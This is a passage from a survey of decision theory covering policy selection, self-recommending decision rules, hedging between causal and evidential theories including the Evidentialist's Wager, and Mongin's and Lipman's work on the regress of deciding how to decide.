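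Soares and Fallenstein argue for the second view by comparing two kinds of agent. An agent who selects a whole policy can always select the policy of doing what seems best after each observation, but an agent who waits for the observation and then picks the best act cannot always carry out the best policy. They trace the idea of selecting policies to Gauthier's 1994 work. Their argument shows that selecting a policy is at least as good as waiting to pick an act when we evaluate both before the observations. A causal theorist who evaluates acts after the observations can grant this, so the argument does not settle which point of view is right.

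A theory can also select policies while keeping part of causal theory. In the Oxford thesis *What decision theory provides the best procedure for identifying the best action*, Barnett accepts that causal dependence is the right kind of dependence between an option and its outcome. According to Barnett, standard causal theory goes wrong in Newcomb's problem because it ignores predictors and simulations, which respond to how the agent *would* act. Barnett's policy-based causal decision theory therefore evaluates policies instead of single acts.

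An agent who follows this theory sometimes disregards what she has observed. Barnett defends this as necessary for giving proper weight to predictors, and as a virtue when the agent needs to give reliable assurances. Suppose a neighbour will help her today only if he expects her to help him next week. If she reconsiders next week, knowing that he has already helped her, she will find that she gains nothing by helping him. A neighbour who foresees this will not help her.

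The theory also needs an account of what a policy is and when it exists, and Barnett discusses both questions at length. A predictor can respond causally to an agent's policy only if the agent already has it, or has whatever gives rise to it, when the predictor examines her.

The same question arises for Wolfgang Spohn, who argues in *Reversing 30 years of discussion* that causal theorists should one-box. Ordinary decision models treat the agent's act as uncaused. Spohn's model also includes the agent's *decision situation*, meaning the beliefs, desires and intentions from which she acts. In *Application for a Koselleck Projekt*, he points out that a decision situation can have effects independently of the act. His main example is Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle from 1983. A billionaire offers a million dollars to anyone who, at midnight, intends to drink a toxin the next day that will make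 them ill for a day. He pays for the intention alone, so when the time comes to drink the toxin, there seems to be no reason to do it. Spohn argues that drinking the toxin and one-boxing are both rational once the model includes the effects of the decision situation itself.

Causal theorists can object that an intention formed after the predictor's examination cannot have influenced it. The model supports one-boxing only if the decision situation that leads to the act was already in place, or already coming about, when the predictor made the examination.

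### Evaluating one's later point of view

Adopting a procedure can also change how the agent will later see her options. In *Reflective choice*, Spohn (2025) builds a decision rule for such changes. On the usual definition, a strategy makes later acts depend on external events. Spohn argues that it should make them depend on the decision situations the agent might be in, because she can respond to an event only if it changes her beliefs. This broader definition covers forgetting, addiction and changes of taste as well as learning.

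When the agent only learns things, Spohn's *Strategic Rationality* defines the value of a strategy as a probability-weighted average over the decision situations she might reach next. For each situation, she evaluates the rest of the strategy with the beliefs and desires she will have there. This makes sense for learning, since she expects her better-informed self to judge well. But under the same formula, her later beliefs and desires would count just as much if she had forgotten the facts or become addicted.

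Economists usually turn to sophisticated choice. Spohn objects in *Foundations of Decision Theory and Free Will* that the agent then predicts her future preferences but never evaluates them. Suppose taking a course has a disutility of 1 and would give her a taste for wine. Wine is worth 0 to her now and would be worth 5 afterwards. By her present preferences, taking the course is a loss of 1, so under sophisticated choice she should not take it. This seems right if she regards the new taste as an addiction and wrong if she regards it as an education, but the utilities are the same in both cases. Spohn's *Why the Received Models of Considering Preference Change Must Fail* uses similar pairs of scenarios, which fit the same model but call for different strategies.

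Reflective choice therefore also depends on how favourable the agent thinks each change would be. In the earlier *Strategic Rationality*, the agent sorts her possible later viewpoints into superior, inferior and incomparable ones. Roughly, she should seek the superior ones and guard against the inferior ones, as people do when they write something down before they forget it. Spohn offers no objective standard for these assessments, so two agents with the same beliefs and desires can rationally make different plans.

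This approach explains why the one-boxing pill is an unusual case. A later viewpoint can have good side effects without being a good guide. A causal theorist can think the pill would give her a worse view of the choice between the boxes, yet still want to take it because of how the predictor will respond.

### Why no rule recommends itself everywhere

A short argument shows that an agent can have reason to replace any decision procedure that takes consequences seriously, if others can detect which procedure the agent uses.

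Let R be any detectable rule. An agent uses R today to decide whether to keep it or switch to another procedure. Tomorrow an infallible inspector will pay her $1 million if she no longer has R and nothing if she still does. No further choices follow. In every state of the world, keeping R yields 0 and switching yields 1,000,000. If R *respects utility*, in Chu and Halpern's sense of ranking acts with constant utilities by those utilities, it must rank switching higher, and so it rules out keeping R in this environment.

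The argument applies to all four rules the patient could use to choose a medicine. It also applies under causal, evidential and functional supposition, because the agent's choice today causes the payment tomorrow. A rule that ignores consequences can escape the argument. "Always keep the procedure you have" recommends itself in every situation, but adding that instruction to any other procedure, however bad, would make that procedure recommend itself too.

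Under some rules, an agent should switch even if the inspector is sometimes wrong. Suppose the inspector is right with probability d and, prize aside, R would earn the agent B more than the alternative over the rest of her life. An expected utility maximiser should switch if the prize is larger than B/(2d − 1). If B is $10,000 and the inspector is right 60 per cent of the time, she should switch for any prize above $50,000. Maximin, by contrast, permits an agent to keep using maximin when the inspector might make a mistake and nothing else is at stake, because the worst outcome is no prize whether or not she switches.

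We can avoid this result by considering only environments that reward or punish an agent solely for her policy, regardless of the reasoning that led her to it. In these environments, the rule that selects, before any observations, the policy with the highest expected utility permits itself, because every alternative procedure also yields some policy, and none of these policies has a higher expected utility. This restriction excludes the inspector, who pays for the absence of R even if the agent's new procedure would pick the same acts in every other problem. Yudkowsky and Soares regard environments that penalise a particular way of reasoning as unfair.

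However, a causal theorist could propose a narrower definition, counting environments as fair only if they respond to what the agent has actually done. This would exclude predictors, and a causal agent would have no reason to replace her theory with one that picks different acts. Each side can define fairness to favour its own theory, so appealing to fairness cannot settle the dispute without some independent reason for the definition.

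Barnett notes that when choosing a decision theory to program into an artificial agent, we can legitimately dismiss a problem because the agent would never meet it in practice. We cannot defend a theory of ideal rationality in this way.

To answer the practical question, we would weight each environment by its probability, as the formula for V(r) does. Inspectors who pay people to abandon one specific rule are presumably rare, but people often try to judge whether someone will keep a promise or give in to a threat. Spohn remarks that we reveal our states of mind through speech, gestures, facial expressions and emotions we cannot hide. Barnett thinks predictors matter much more for artificial agents, since others may be able to read their source code or run copies of them.

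### Rules that an agent can follow only imperfectly

So far, we have assumed that the agent can carry out any rule she adopts. In *Decision Theory without Luminosity*, Isaacs and Levinstein argue that nobody can follow a decision theory with perfect reliability, because people are not always certain of their own credences, utilities or available acts. For example, a man may reach for a $100 note on the pavement and have his back give out, in which case picking it up was never one of his options.

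This uncertainty can lead a standard expected utility maximiser to accept bets that she is bound to lose. Suppose Jane's credence in rain is either 0.6 (high) or 0.4 (low), and she thinks each is equally likely to be her actual credence. Whichever it is, she regards the weather as independent of it. Someone offers her two bets, each of which costs 25 cents and can pay $1:

| | Bet 1 pays if it rains and her credence is low | Bet 2 pays if it stays dry and her credence is high |
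|---|---|---|
| Her credence is high | probability 0.3, so she buys and loses | probability 0.2, so she declines |
| Her credence is low | probability 0.2, so she declines | probability 0.3, so she buys and loses |

In either case she buys exactly the bet that her own state of mind prevents her from winning.

Isaacs and Levinstein propose replacing each standard theory with a *self-confident* version, which calculates expected utility using the agent's credences conditional on her actual credences, utilities and options, even if she does not know them. If Jane's credence is high, the self-confident theory gives Bet 1 no chance of paying and Bet 2 a 0.4 chance, so she should buy Bet 2, which has an expected profit of 15 cents. If her credence is low, the same calculation favours Bet 1.

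Their argument for the change relies on a theorem that I. J. Good published in 1967. Good proved that when acts and states are independent, an agent expects to choose at least as well by using her credences conditional on the true answer to some question as by using her present credences. According to Jane's high credences, the expected profit is 5 cents from the standard choice and 25 cents from choosing with those credences conditional on her actual state of mind.

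This does not show that every standard maximiser would choose to switch. The theorem compares one fixed set of credences with its conditional version. Isaacs and Levinstein acknowledge that the comparison may fail when the agent considers "my credences, whatever they are", as someone who does not know her own credences may have to. The theorem also does not extend to cases where acts and states depend on each other. For those cases, Isaacs and Levinstein argue that more accurate credences cannot be worse for making decisions, so a theory that prefers the less accurate ones must be mistaken. Evidential theorists, who sometimes pay to avoid information, need not accept this.

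A more obvious objection is that the agent cannot consult facts about herself that she does not know. A self-confident agent would bet her life for a nickel that her decision situation is the one she is actually in. She would win, but she might expect to die and have no idea why she had accepted the bet. Isaacs and Levinstein reply that standard theories have the same problem, since an agent who is unsure of her credences cannot tell what she should do under those theories either.

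Self-confident causal theory is sometimes easier to follow than standard causal theory. In one example, Paul can press a button that kills all psychopaths. He thinks he is probably not a psychopath, but he also thinks that only a psychopath would press the button, and he does not know whether he wants all psychopaths dead. If he does want this, he is probably a psychopath himself and should not press the button. If he does not, he has no reason to press it. Paul can therefore work out what self-confident causal theory recommends without knowing his own utilities, whereas what standard causal theory recommends depends on them.

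Isaacs and Levinstein also describe someone building a robot, Hal, who will never be certain of his own credences. The builder can still give Hal a self-confident decision function, because the function can respond to Hal's credences without Hal knowing what they are. This is a good reason to install the function in Hal, but less clearly a reason for a person to accept the theory as a guide, since she has no builder to connect her acts to facts she cannot identify.

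## Dividing confidence among several decision theories

The builder of a robot like Hal can pick one decision theory and install it, but a person facing a choice may be unsure which theory is correct. Suppose she faces Newcomb's problem with a credence of 0.9 in causal theory and 0.1 in evidential theory. Two-boxing is better by only $1,000 according to causal theory, while one-boxing is better by $979,000 according to evidential theory. An agent who *hedges* considers these amounts as well as her credences in the theories.

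### Nozick's weighted sum

In *The Nature of Rationality* (1993), Nozick proposed that an agent should maximise *decision-value*, a weighted sum of an act's causal, evidential and symbolic utility. If we set symbolic utility aside for now and give evidential value a weight of w, the rule is

DV(a) = w × (evidential value of a) + (1 − w) × (causal value of a)

In Newcomb's problem, one-boxing has the higher decision-value when 979,000w > 1,000(1 − w), where w is the weight given to evidential reasoning. This holds when w is above 1/980, or about 0.1 per cent, so even an agent who gives causal reasoning 99.8 per cent of the weight should take one box.

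If the transparent box holds r dollars, one-boxing is better by 980,000 − r on evidential theory, and two-boxing is better by r on causal theory. The decision-value of one-boxing then exceeds that of two-boxing by 980,000w − r, so the verdict changes to two-boxing when r rises above 980,000w.

| Transparent box holds | One-boxing's lead on evidential theory | Two-boxing's lead on causal theory | One-box if w is above |
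|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 980,000 | 0 | 0 |
| $1,000 | 979,000 | 1,000 | 0.1% |
| $98,000 | 882,000 | 98,000 | 10% |
| $490,000 | 490,000 | 490,000 | 50% |
| $980,000 | 0 | 980,000 | no value of w |

With w at 10 per cent, the agent takes one box if the transparent box holds less than $98,000, and both boxes if it holds more. She would take both for any amount above zero if she followed only causal theory, and one for any amount below $980,000 if she followed only evidential theory.

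Nozick's 1991 lectures, *Decisions of Principle, Principles of Decision*, explain the symbolic component. An act that stands for something the agent values can take on some of that value, even if it does nothing to bring that thing about. Nozick suggests that some drug laws keep their support despite evidence that they don't reduce drug use, because they symbolise reducing it. Symbolic utility needs its own term because it does not follow an expected value formula. A one-in-ten chance of reaching a goal may have much less than a tenth of the goal's symbolic utility, or none. Nozick also thinks that certainty has symbolic utility, which might explain the Allais preferences. He leaves a detailed theory of symbolic utility to others, so it is hard to say what his full rule recommends when symbols matter.

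### Weights as credences

On Nozick's view, causal and evidential reasoning both have normative force, and the weights measure how much each has. MacAskill (2016), in *Smokers, psychos, and decision-theoretic uncertainty*, argues for treating the weights instead as the agent's credences in the theories. The *meta expected value* of an act is the sum of its values on the different theories, each multiplied by her credence in that theory. The arithmetic for Newcomb's problem stays the same, but the agent can now set the weights by asking how convincing the arguments for each theory are. Nozick's version gives her no comparable way to decide whether evidential reasoning deserves a tenth of the weight or half.

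MacAskill supports hedging with two cases. In one, the opaque box holds a million doses of a cure for a fatal disease if the predictor expected one-boxing, and the transparent box holds a stick of gum. In the other, the transparent box holds a million doses, and the opaque box holds another million plus the gum if the predictor expected one-boxing. Evidential theory recommends one-boxing in both cases, and causal theory recommends two-boxing. MacAskill judges that one should take one box in the first case and both in the second, because the other choice in each case risks a million lives for a stick of gum.

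An agent who used the weighted sum and faced both cases at once would one-box in the first and two-box in the second, a combination that neither theory recommends. Nozick's view implies that this is rational without qualification, while MacAskill's implies that it is rational given the agent's uncertainty, even though she may be certain that the correct theory, whichever it is, recommends something else.

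In *The Evidentialist's Wager*, MacAskill, Vallinder and colleagues report that participants in a study were more likely to one-box when more was at stake on evidential theory than on causal theory. The credence-weighted sum can also explain some judgements that seem to conflict. In the *Smoking Lesion*, a lesion causes both a desire to smoke and lung cancer, while smoking itself is harmless. Most people think that someone who enjoys smoking should smoke, but evidential theory recommends against it. Most people also think that Paul should not press the button that kills all psychopaths, but standard causal theory recommends pressing it if he is confident enough that he is not a psychopath. MacAskill estimates that the evidential stakes are about 10 times the causal stakes in the smoking case, 99 times in Newcomb's problem (allowing for the falling value of extra money), and more than 99 times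 for the button. An agent with a credence of 5 per cent in evidential theory would therefore smoke, take one box, and not press the button.

These judgements then give little support to evidential theory. When the stakes are equal, with $10 in the transparent box and possibly $20 in the opaque one, MacAskill feels almost no inclination to one-box. He starts to feel one only when the opaque box might hold about 20 times as much as the transparent box, which again corresponds to a credence of about 5 per cent.

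Doubts about the story could produce the same pattern. A causal theorist should one-box if she has even a 0.2 per cent suspicion that her choice influences what is in the opaque box, by the same calculation as for the one-boxing pill. MacAskill replies that his judgements about the two medical cases would stay the same if ten thousand lives were at stake instead of the gum. That makes a faint suspicion a less likely explanation, but only for people who share his judgements.

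The value of information gives a stronger reason to hedge. MacAskill and colleagues imagine a $5 book from the distant future that proves which decision theory is correct. The prospective buyer must choose between taking only box B and taking both box A and box B. The boxes hold doses of a cure, and each dose saves one life. Box A contains one dose. Box B contains ten if a predictor who is right 99 per cent of the time expected her to take only B, and is empty otherwise. According to evidential theory, taking only B is better by 8.8 lives in expectation, while according to causal theory, taking both is better by one life.

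Under each theory, she should save the $5 and choose immediately, yet it seems reckless not to read the book first. The weighted sum explains why. If she has a credence of 0.5 in each theory, she will take only box B unless she reads the book. The book has an even chance of leading her to take both boxes, which by the standards of causal theory saves one more life, so reading it is worth half a life.

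### The Evidentialist's Wager

The argument that gives the paper by MacAskill and colleagues its title starts from the same choice between doses. Suppose an altruistic agent has a credence of only 1 per cent in evidential theory. One-boxing's lead of 8.8 lives then counts for 0.088, and two-boxing's lead of 1 life counts for 0.99, so she should take both boxes. One-boxing's lead would have to be at least 11.25 times as large to change the verdict.

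The evidential stakes can become that large if many other agents face similar problems and reason much as she does. Her one-boxing is then evidence that they will one-box too, and so that more people will be cured. Her choice has no causal influence on them, so the causal stakes stay at 1 life. Eleven exact copies of her would be enough to change the verdict. If her one-boxing raises the probability that each other agent one-boxes by only one percentage point, each adds 0.088 lives to the evidential stakes, and about 1,025 agents would be enough.

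| Other agents, each one percentage point more likely to one-box | One-boxing's lead on evidential theory | Multiplied by 0.01 | Two-boxing's lead, multiplied by 0.99 | Favours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.8 | 0.09 | 0.99 | Two-boxing |
| 1,000 | 96.8 | 0.97 | 0.99 | Two-boxing |
| 1,100 | 105.6 | 1.06 | 0.99 | One-boxing |
| 1,000,000 | 88,008.8 | 880.09 | 0.99 | One-boxing |

MacAskill and colleagues consider these numbers conservative. They cite Nick Bostrom's estimate that the Earth could support 10¹⁶ future human lives, and some of these people would presumably approach such problems in a similar way. They conclude that an altruistic agent should usually act as evidential theory recommends, even if she thinks causal theory is much more likely to be correct. The argument depends on the agent's altruism, because an agent who cared only about her own winnings would gain nothing from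 what the others receive.

Some agents might instead tend to do the opposite of what she does. If they exactly balanced the agents who tend to decide as she does, the extra evidential stakes would cancel out, but MacAskill and colleagues think this would be a remarkable coincidence. If the opposite-minded agents were more numerous, evidential theory would still dominate the weighted sum, but it would recommend two-boxing. The practical advice therefore depends on which group of distant strangers is larger. MacAskill and colleagues argue that more of them resemble her, since she has no reason to think she is unusual.

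If the universe is infinite, it may contain infinitely many copies of her. The number of lives saved is then infinite whether they all one-box or all two-box, so we cannot rank the options by their totals. One solution is to draw larger and larger regions around her and compare the expected number of lives saved within each. According to evidential theory, one-boxing's lead grows without limit as the regions grow, so *any* positive credence in that theory is eventually enough to favor one-boxing. But moving people to different places can reverse this method's ranking even if everyone stays equally well off, which is hard to justify. MacAskill and colleagues acknowledge that every known way of comparing infinite worlds has serious problems.

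### Do the theories share a scale?

A weighted sum requires a unit of value on one theory to count for as much as a unit on another. Philosophers have mainly discussed this requirement for moral theories. *Suppositional Desires and Rational Choice Under Moral Uncertainty* (Makins 2025) also concerns moral theories. In its example, a lottery winner can give her money to a malaria charity or to her family. She has a credence of 0.4 in an impartial moral view, on which the options are worth 1,000 and 10, and a credence of 0.6 in a family-centred view, on which they are worth 40 and 60. The weighted totals are 424 for the charity and 40 for the family.

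The second view, however, determines only how differences in value compare. The numbers 2,000 and 3,000 represent it just as well as 40 and 60, but using them changes the totals to 1,600 for the charity and 1,804 for the family. Where the money goes therefore depends on which numbers we use, and neither view determines that choice.

Causal and evidential decision theory are easier to compare. MacAskill and colleagues point out that both use the agent's own utilities, so a life saved counts the same on both. We can still compare them if we have to derive her utilities from her preferences. Supposing something she is already certain of changes nothing on either theory, so her preferences under that supposition can fix one utility function for both. Joyce's theorem about supposition makes this construction possible.

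This common scale lets the evidential stakes grow with the number of agents, so a critic might say that it is biased towards evidential theory. MacAskill and colleagues reply with a case in which another agent makes those stakes smaller. A donor who will give her winnings to charity can take either the second of two boxes or both. The first box holds $10,000. The second holds $20,000 if a predictor who is right 99 per cent of the time expected her to take only that box, and is otherwise empty. Her evil twin faces the same problem with half the money, always chooses as she does, and gives his winnings to a cause that undoes as much good per dollar as her charity does. On causal theory, two-boxing is better by $10,000, with or without the twin. On evidential theory, one-boxing is better by $9,600 without him, but by only $4,800 with him. The twin therefore raises the credence in evidential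 theory that she needs to justify one-boxing from about 51 per cent to about 68 per cent.

Other decision theories are harder to put on one scale. We often measure utilities by preferences between lotteries, and expected utility theory and risk-weighted theory interpret those preferences differently. With the risk function R(p) = p², the traveller who is indifferent between Bangkok and a three-in-four chance of Cardiff assigns Bangkok a utility of 0.75 on expected utility theory but 0.56 on risk-weighted theory. For the patient, medicine 1 is better by 0.36 on risk-weighted theory, while medicine 2 is better by 0.6 on expected utility theory. It seems that she should take medicine 1 if her credence in expected utility theory is below 0.375, but this comparison works only if we have some other way to measure her utilities.

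Maximin is worse still because it uses only the order of outcomes. Medicine 1's lead of 3 to 0 therefore has no meaningful size that we could weigh against a lead of 0.6 on expected utility theory. E-admissibility only divides the medicines into permitted and forbidden ones, so it provides nothing to weigh. Makins describes the same obstacle for moral codes such as the Ten Commandments, which forbid acts without ranking them.

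His remedy is to ask how much the agent would desire an option, supposing a given theory is true, instead of how much value the theory assigns to it. Causal and evidential theory already draw their values from the agent, so little would change for them. A patient considering maximin could ask how much she would prefer medicine 1 if she supposed maximin correct. This would give her a number, but the number would measure her own attitude, and another patient with the same credences and utilities could reasonably arrive at a different one.

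### Large stakes and small credences

Hedging is attractive because it is sensitive to stakes, but this also means that a very improbable theory can determine the choice. We wear seat belts although we don't expect to crash, and a small credence in a theory can similarly be worth acting on. The Wager takes this much further. If ten million other agents are each one percentage point more likely to one-box when the agent does, the evidential lead is about 880,000 lives, and a credence of just over one in a million in evidential theory is enough for her to one-box. Makins calls such effects "swamping". A limit on how much value any outcome can have might prevent them, but he notes that such limits raise disputes of their own. His remedy would do little here, since the large numbers come from the agent's own concern for other people.

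She could also give evidential decision theory (EDT) no credence at all. The forum discussion *If we can find a problem where EDT clearly and irrevocably gives the wrong answer* proposes this, using the researcher's blackmail message about a scandal as the problem. One reply is that so strict a standard could rule out every theory, unless we count only fair problems. It is also hard to justify a credence of exactly zero from a judgement about one case. A tiny credence gives only limited protection, because about a thousand times as many similar agents would offset a thousandfold drop in it.

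The Wager can still apply to someone who rejects evidential theory, because MacAskill and colleagues extend the argument to functional theory. On functional theory, an agent should refuse to pay the blackmailer, but her choice is still linked to the choices of others who reason the same way. Once the message has arrived, paying is better by $50 million on evidential theory, and refusing is better by $100 million on causal theory. If she hedges by dividing her credence between these two theories, she should pay only if her credence in evidential theory is above two thirds.

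### Following one's favourite theory

An agent can avoid both the shared scale and swamping by following whichever theory she finds most credible, an approach called *My Favourite Theory*. Gustafsson and Torpman's *In defence of my favourite theory* (2014) defended it for moral uncertainty. They argued that it gives consistent advice over time without comparing values between theories. They also argued that its main rivals either need a non-arbitrary way to make those comparisons or lead to the moral equivalent of *money pumps*, series of choices that leave an agent worse off with nothing in return.

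The most obvious problem with following only the theory one has most credence in is that it ignores stakes. An agent with a credence of 51 per cent in causal theory would risk the million doses for the stick of gum. The rule can also require an act that she thinks is probably wrong. If she has a credence of 0.4 in causal theory, 0.3 in evidential theory and 0.3 in functional theory, she must two-box in Newcomb's problem, although she has a credence of 0.6 that one-boxing is right. Counting evidential and functional theory as one theory would reverse the advice, so she needs a principle for deciding when two theories count as one. Gustafsson and Torpman suggested treating two theories as the same only if the agent is certain she will never face a case where they give different advice. By that standard, anyone who might receive the blackmail message should count evidential and functional theory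 separately.

Defenders can answer that the first complaint assumes the comparison of stakes they reject. Gustafsson (2022), in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, raises an objection that does not depend on that comparison. His example involves two moral theories, but a pair of Newcomb problems can have the same structure. Suppose the agent has a credence of 0.5 in each of causal and evidential theory, and is about to read an argument that will raise one of these credences to 0.6. A perfect predictor has already filled the boxes for two problems. In each, the opaque box holds $4,000 if the predictor expected one-boxing. The agent will face the first problem if the argument favours causal theory and the second if it favours evidential theory.

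| | Transparent box | Her favourite theory picks | Compared with the other option, on causal theory | Compared with the other option, on evidential theory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First problem | $1,000 | Two-boxing | $1,000 better | $3,000 worse |
| Second problem | $3,000 | One-boxing | $3,000 worse | $1,000 better |

If causal theory is correct, there is a 0.6 chance that the argument favours it. On causal theory, her plan is then worth $600 less than doing the opposite in both problems (0.6 × 1,000 − 0.4 × 3,000 = −600). The same calculation gives −600 if evidential theory is correct. She therefore knows in advance that the opposite plan is better by $600 whichever theory is correct, without comparing a dollar on one theory with a dollar on the other. An agent who hedges would follow the opposite plan.

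The example is artificial because the problem she faces depends on the argument she reads, but Gustafsson also constructs a more complex case without this link. He says a similar difficulty affects several other methods that avoid comparing values, including choosing whichever act is most likely to be right. An agent who is certain of a single theory never faces this difficulty.

Proponents of hedging still have to explain in what sense an agent *ought* to hedge. Someone uncertain about ethics can say that what is rational given her uncertainty differs from what morality requires. But a decision theory already specifies what is rational, so MacAskill and colleagues doubt that someone uncertain about decision theory can draw the same distinction. They therefore conclude only that if an altruistic agent ought to hedge, she should usually follow evidential theory.

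The weights may also depend on the choice. MacAskill describes Sophie, who has a credence of 0.51 in evidential theory and the rest in causal theory. One-boxing would save 2 million lives on either theory. Two-boxing would save 1 million on evidential theory and 3 million on causal theory. With her present credences, two-boxing is worth 1.98 million, so she should one-box. But Sophie regards what typical people do in such cases as evidence about which theory is correct, and she considers herself typical. If she two-boxes, her credence in causal theory will rise to 0.6. With those credences, two-boxing is worth 2.2 million. An evidential way of weighing the theories uses them and so favours two-boxing, although she can foresee that it will almost certainly save only 1 million people.

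Evidential theorists often argue that one-boxers end up richer, but here the evidential way of weighing the theories leads to the poorer result. MacAskill takes this as some evidence for causal theory at the first level too. Sophie must still choose between two ways of weighing the theories, and she may be as uncertain about that choice as she was about the boxes.

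## The cost of deliberating and the regress of deciding how to decide

An agent who is unsure which decision theory is correct and how to weigh the candidates can keep asking higher-order questions without end. Answering them takes time and effort, which the calculations so far have left out. Once we include these, she also has to decide how much to think before she acts, and that decision may itself need thought.

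### What further thought is worth

The value of deliberating before a choice is the expected utility of the best act afterwards, minus the expected utility of the best act now, minus the cost of deliberating. To calculate the first quantity, we find the best act for each conclusion the agent might reach and average the expected utilities of those acts.

For the patient with a credence of 0.4 in illness 1, the best act now is medicine 2, which is worth 6. A perfect test would let her take medicine 1 if she has illness 1 and medicine 2 if she has illness 2. That is worth 0.4 × 9 + 0.6 × 10 = 9.6, so she should take the test if it costs less than 3.6. If the test is right with probability d under either illness, its value before costs is 7.8d − 4.2, which is 2.04 for a test that is right 80 per cent of the time. The value falls to zero at about 54 per cent, because with a less reliable test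 she would choose medicine 2 whatever the result.

Thinking can be worth its cost in the same way, even though it brings in no new facts. *How to Decide How to Decide How to* (Lipman, 1991) begins with a problem that Savage raised in 1967. Someone required to bet on a remote digit of π would have to compute that digit to comply fully with expected utility theory, even if the computation cost more than the prize. Savage asked whether the theory could allow for the cost of thinking without paradox.

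Deciding whether to think also takes thought. Suppose the patient has no test but could study her medical records at a cost of 3. There is an even chance that the records are complete and will reveal her illness. Otherwise they are useless. Studying them adds 0.5 × 3.6 = 1.8 on average, which is less than 3, so she should choose a medicine at once.

But she could first check whether the records are complete, and study them only if they are. This plan is worth 0.5 × (9.6 − 3) + 0.5 × 6 = 6.3 before the cost of checking, so she should check if it costs less than 0.3. She may not know what checking costs either, and could look into that first. At each step, answering a further question could change her previous conclusion, but would have its own cost.

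### A regress that never settles

Mongin (2000), in *Does Optimization Imply Rationality?*, states the regress exactly, in a model adapted from a more abstract one that he and Walliser published in 1988. The model has a finite set of states e, a finite set of decisions d and a utility U(e, d). It then builds up rules in levels:

- A level 1 rule r₁ names a decision for each state. The best one, r₁*, names the decision with the highest utility in each state.
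- Using a level 1 rule costs C₁(e, r₁). A level 2 rule names a level 1 rule for each state. The best one, r₂*, names the rule with the highest value of U(e, r₁(e)) − C₁(e, r₁).
- Using a level 2 rule has a cost too, which only a level 3 rule takes into account, and so on.

No level of the regress includes the cost of its own calculation. The regress *converges* if all levels above some point lead back to the same decision. Otherwise, each level's solution is replaced by the next level's.

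Mongin proves that if rules with more distinct decisions cost more to use, then either r₁* gives the same decision in every state or the regress does not converge in any state.

His example is a firm that must set its output when wages may be low or high, and that pays programmers to work out the best level. Suppose its profits are as follows:

| | Low wage | High wage |
|---|---|---|
| Large output | 10 | 2 |
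| Small output | 6 | 4 |

The best level 1 rule is large output when the wage is low and small output when it is high. Suppose a program with two possible answers costs 3 and a program with only one costs 1. When the wage is low, the two-answer program earns 10 − 3 = 7, but a program that always answers "large" earns 9. When the wage is high, the two-answer program earns 1, but a program that always answers "small" earns 3. So the best level 2 rule selects "always large" at the low wage and "always small" at the high wage. But this rule also has two possible answers, so level 3 replaces it with a pair of constant rules, and level 4 does the same to the level 3 rule.

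In this example, the firm produces a large quantity when the wage is low and a small one when it is high, at every level of the regress. Only the instructions for reaching that output keep changing, so the regress would stop immediately if we judged convergence by the output. The result also depends on letting the state affect every level, because the firm can replace a flexible program with a constant one only if it already knows the wage when it selects the program. Mongin grants that the regress would be completely different in character if the state did not affect the costs at all levels together.

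Gilbert Ryle argued in 1949 that intelligent action cannot always require prior planning, because the planning would also have to be intelligent and so would need planning of its own. Mongin replies that some infinite regresses are harmless. For example, game theorists often assume that the rules of a game are common knowledge, meaning that every player knows them, knows that every player knows them, and so on forever. They can define this condition without mentioning infinity, and nobody regards it as absurd.

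Mongin considers a regress more serious when it fails to converge. He calls a principle *reflectively coherent* in a given application if we reach the same conclusion when we also apply the principle to our way of applying it. Optimisation fails this test for the firm. A routine such as "optimise up to level 2, then keep whatever rule you have" passes trivially, but someone who follows it is no longer optimising. Mongin concludes that optimising is sometimes irrational, though he describes his case as an argument, not an impossibility theorem. Constant rules are an exception, but Thorstad (2022), in *Two paradoxes of bounded rationality*, notes that a constant procedure is usually irrational because it ignores the evidence.

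### Lipman's hierarchy of options

Mongin asks whether the best rule at one level is still the best at the next. Lipman reaches a more favourable conclusion by asking instead whether a single model can contain all of an agent's options, including every way she can find out more about them.

In Lipman's main example, act 0 pays $100. Act 1 pays nothing if a certain 500-digit number is prime and $200 if it is not. The agent can see the number, so in one sense she knows everything relevant, but she does not know what follows from it. Lipman represents her uncertainty with two states, "prime" and "not prime", although one of them is logically impossible. He takes this idea from the philosopher Jaakko Hintikka, who used impossible worlds to describe people who do not know all the consequences of what they know. When the agent computes, she discovers that some of these states are impossible. If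 she gives "prime" a probability of 0.4, act 1 has an expected payoff of $120. If she finds out whether the number is prime before choosing, her expected payoff is 0.4 × 100 + 0.6 × 200 = $160, so she should pay up to $40 for the answer.

Working out the answer is therefore another option, and she may be uncertain about that option as well. Lipman adds options and uncertainty in turn:

- D₀ contains the acts, and S₀ contains the states that represent her uncertainty about them.
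- D₁ contains the acts and every procedure that computes something about S₀ before acting. S₁ represents her new uncertainty about these procedures, such as whether her calculator can handle 500 digits.
- D₂ adds procedures that also investigate S₁, such as reading a book on algorithms before choosing one. S₂ represents her uncertainty about those procedures, and so on.

A decision procedure in this model is a branching plan that starts with either an act or a computation. After each possible output of a computation, the plan specifies another computation or an act. Each level includes all the options from the levels below, and adding new options to the model does not change the agent's view of the old ones.

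The sequence has reached a *fixed point* when the states represent all of the agent's uncertainty about her options and the options include every way she could investigate those states.

Collecting the options from all the finite levels generally does not produce a fixed point. Consider a procedure that computes something about S₀, then something about S₁, then something about S₂, without end. It belongs to no finite level, because each finite level allows questions only about the levels below it. But it ought to be among the options, because it is a way of investigating the combined uncertainty. Banning endless procedures does not solve the problem. If the first computation has infinitely many possible outputs, a procedure can investigate S₁ if it gets the first possible output, S₂ if it gets the second, and so on, without ever taking more than two steps.

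Lipman therefore continues the sequence through the *transfinite ordinals* (ω, ω + 1, ω + 2 and so on), which come after all the finite numbers. Level ω collects the options from the finite levels, and level ω + 1 adds the procedures that investigate all of those levels together. These procedures bring new uncertainty, which leads to further levels.

His main result is that some level in this longer sequence is a fixed point. Call a level a limit level if, like ω, it comes after infinitely many others but immediately after none of them. The *cofinality* of a limit level is the length of the shortest increasing sequence of lower levels that eventually passes every level below it. A limit level is a fixed point exactly when its cofinality is greater than both a bound on how many parts of her uncertainty the agent can learn about in one computation and the number of *histories* a procedure can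 generate. A history is a possible record of the computations so far and their outputs.

When the cofinality is this large, no procedure can draw on enough different levels to reach the limit. Every procedure that investigates the limit must already belong to some lower level, so the limit adds no new options. The number of histories has an upper bound that depends only on how many outputs a computation can have, so some level is always high enough. For example, if the outputs are finite strings of 0s and 1s, and each computation investigates at most countably many parts of the agent's uncertainty, the first uncountable ordinal is high enough.

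The limit on single computations is essential. If every function of the states counted as a computation, there would be at least as many computations as sets of states. The options would then always outnumber the states, so the states could not represent the agent's uncertainty about all of her options.

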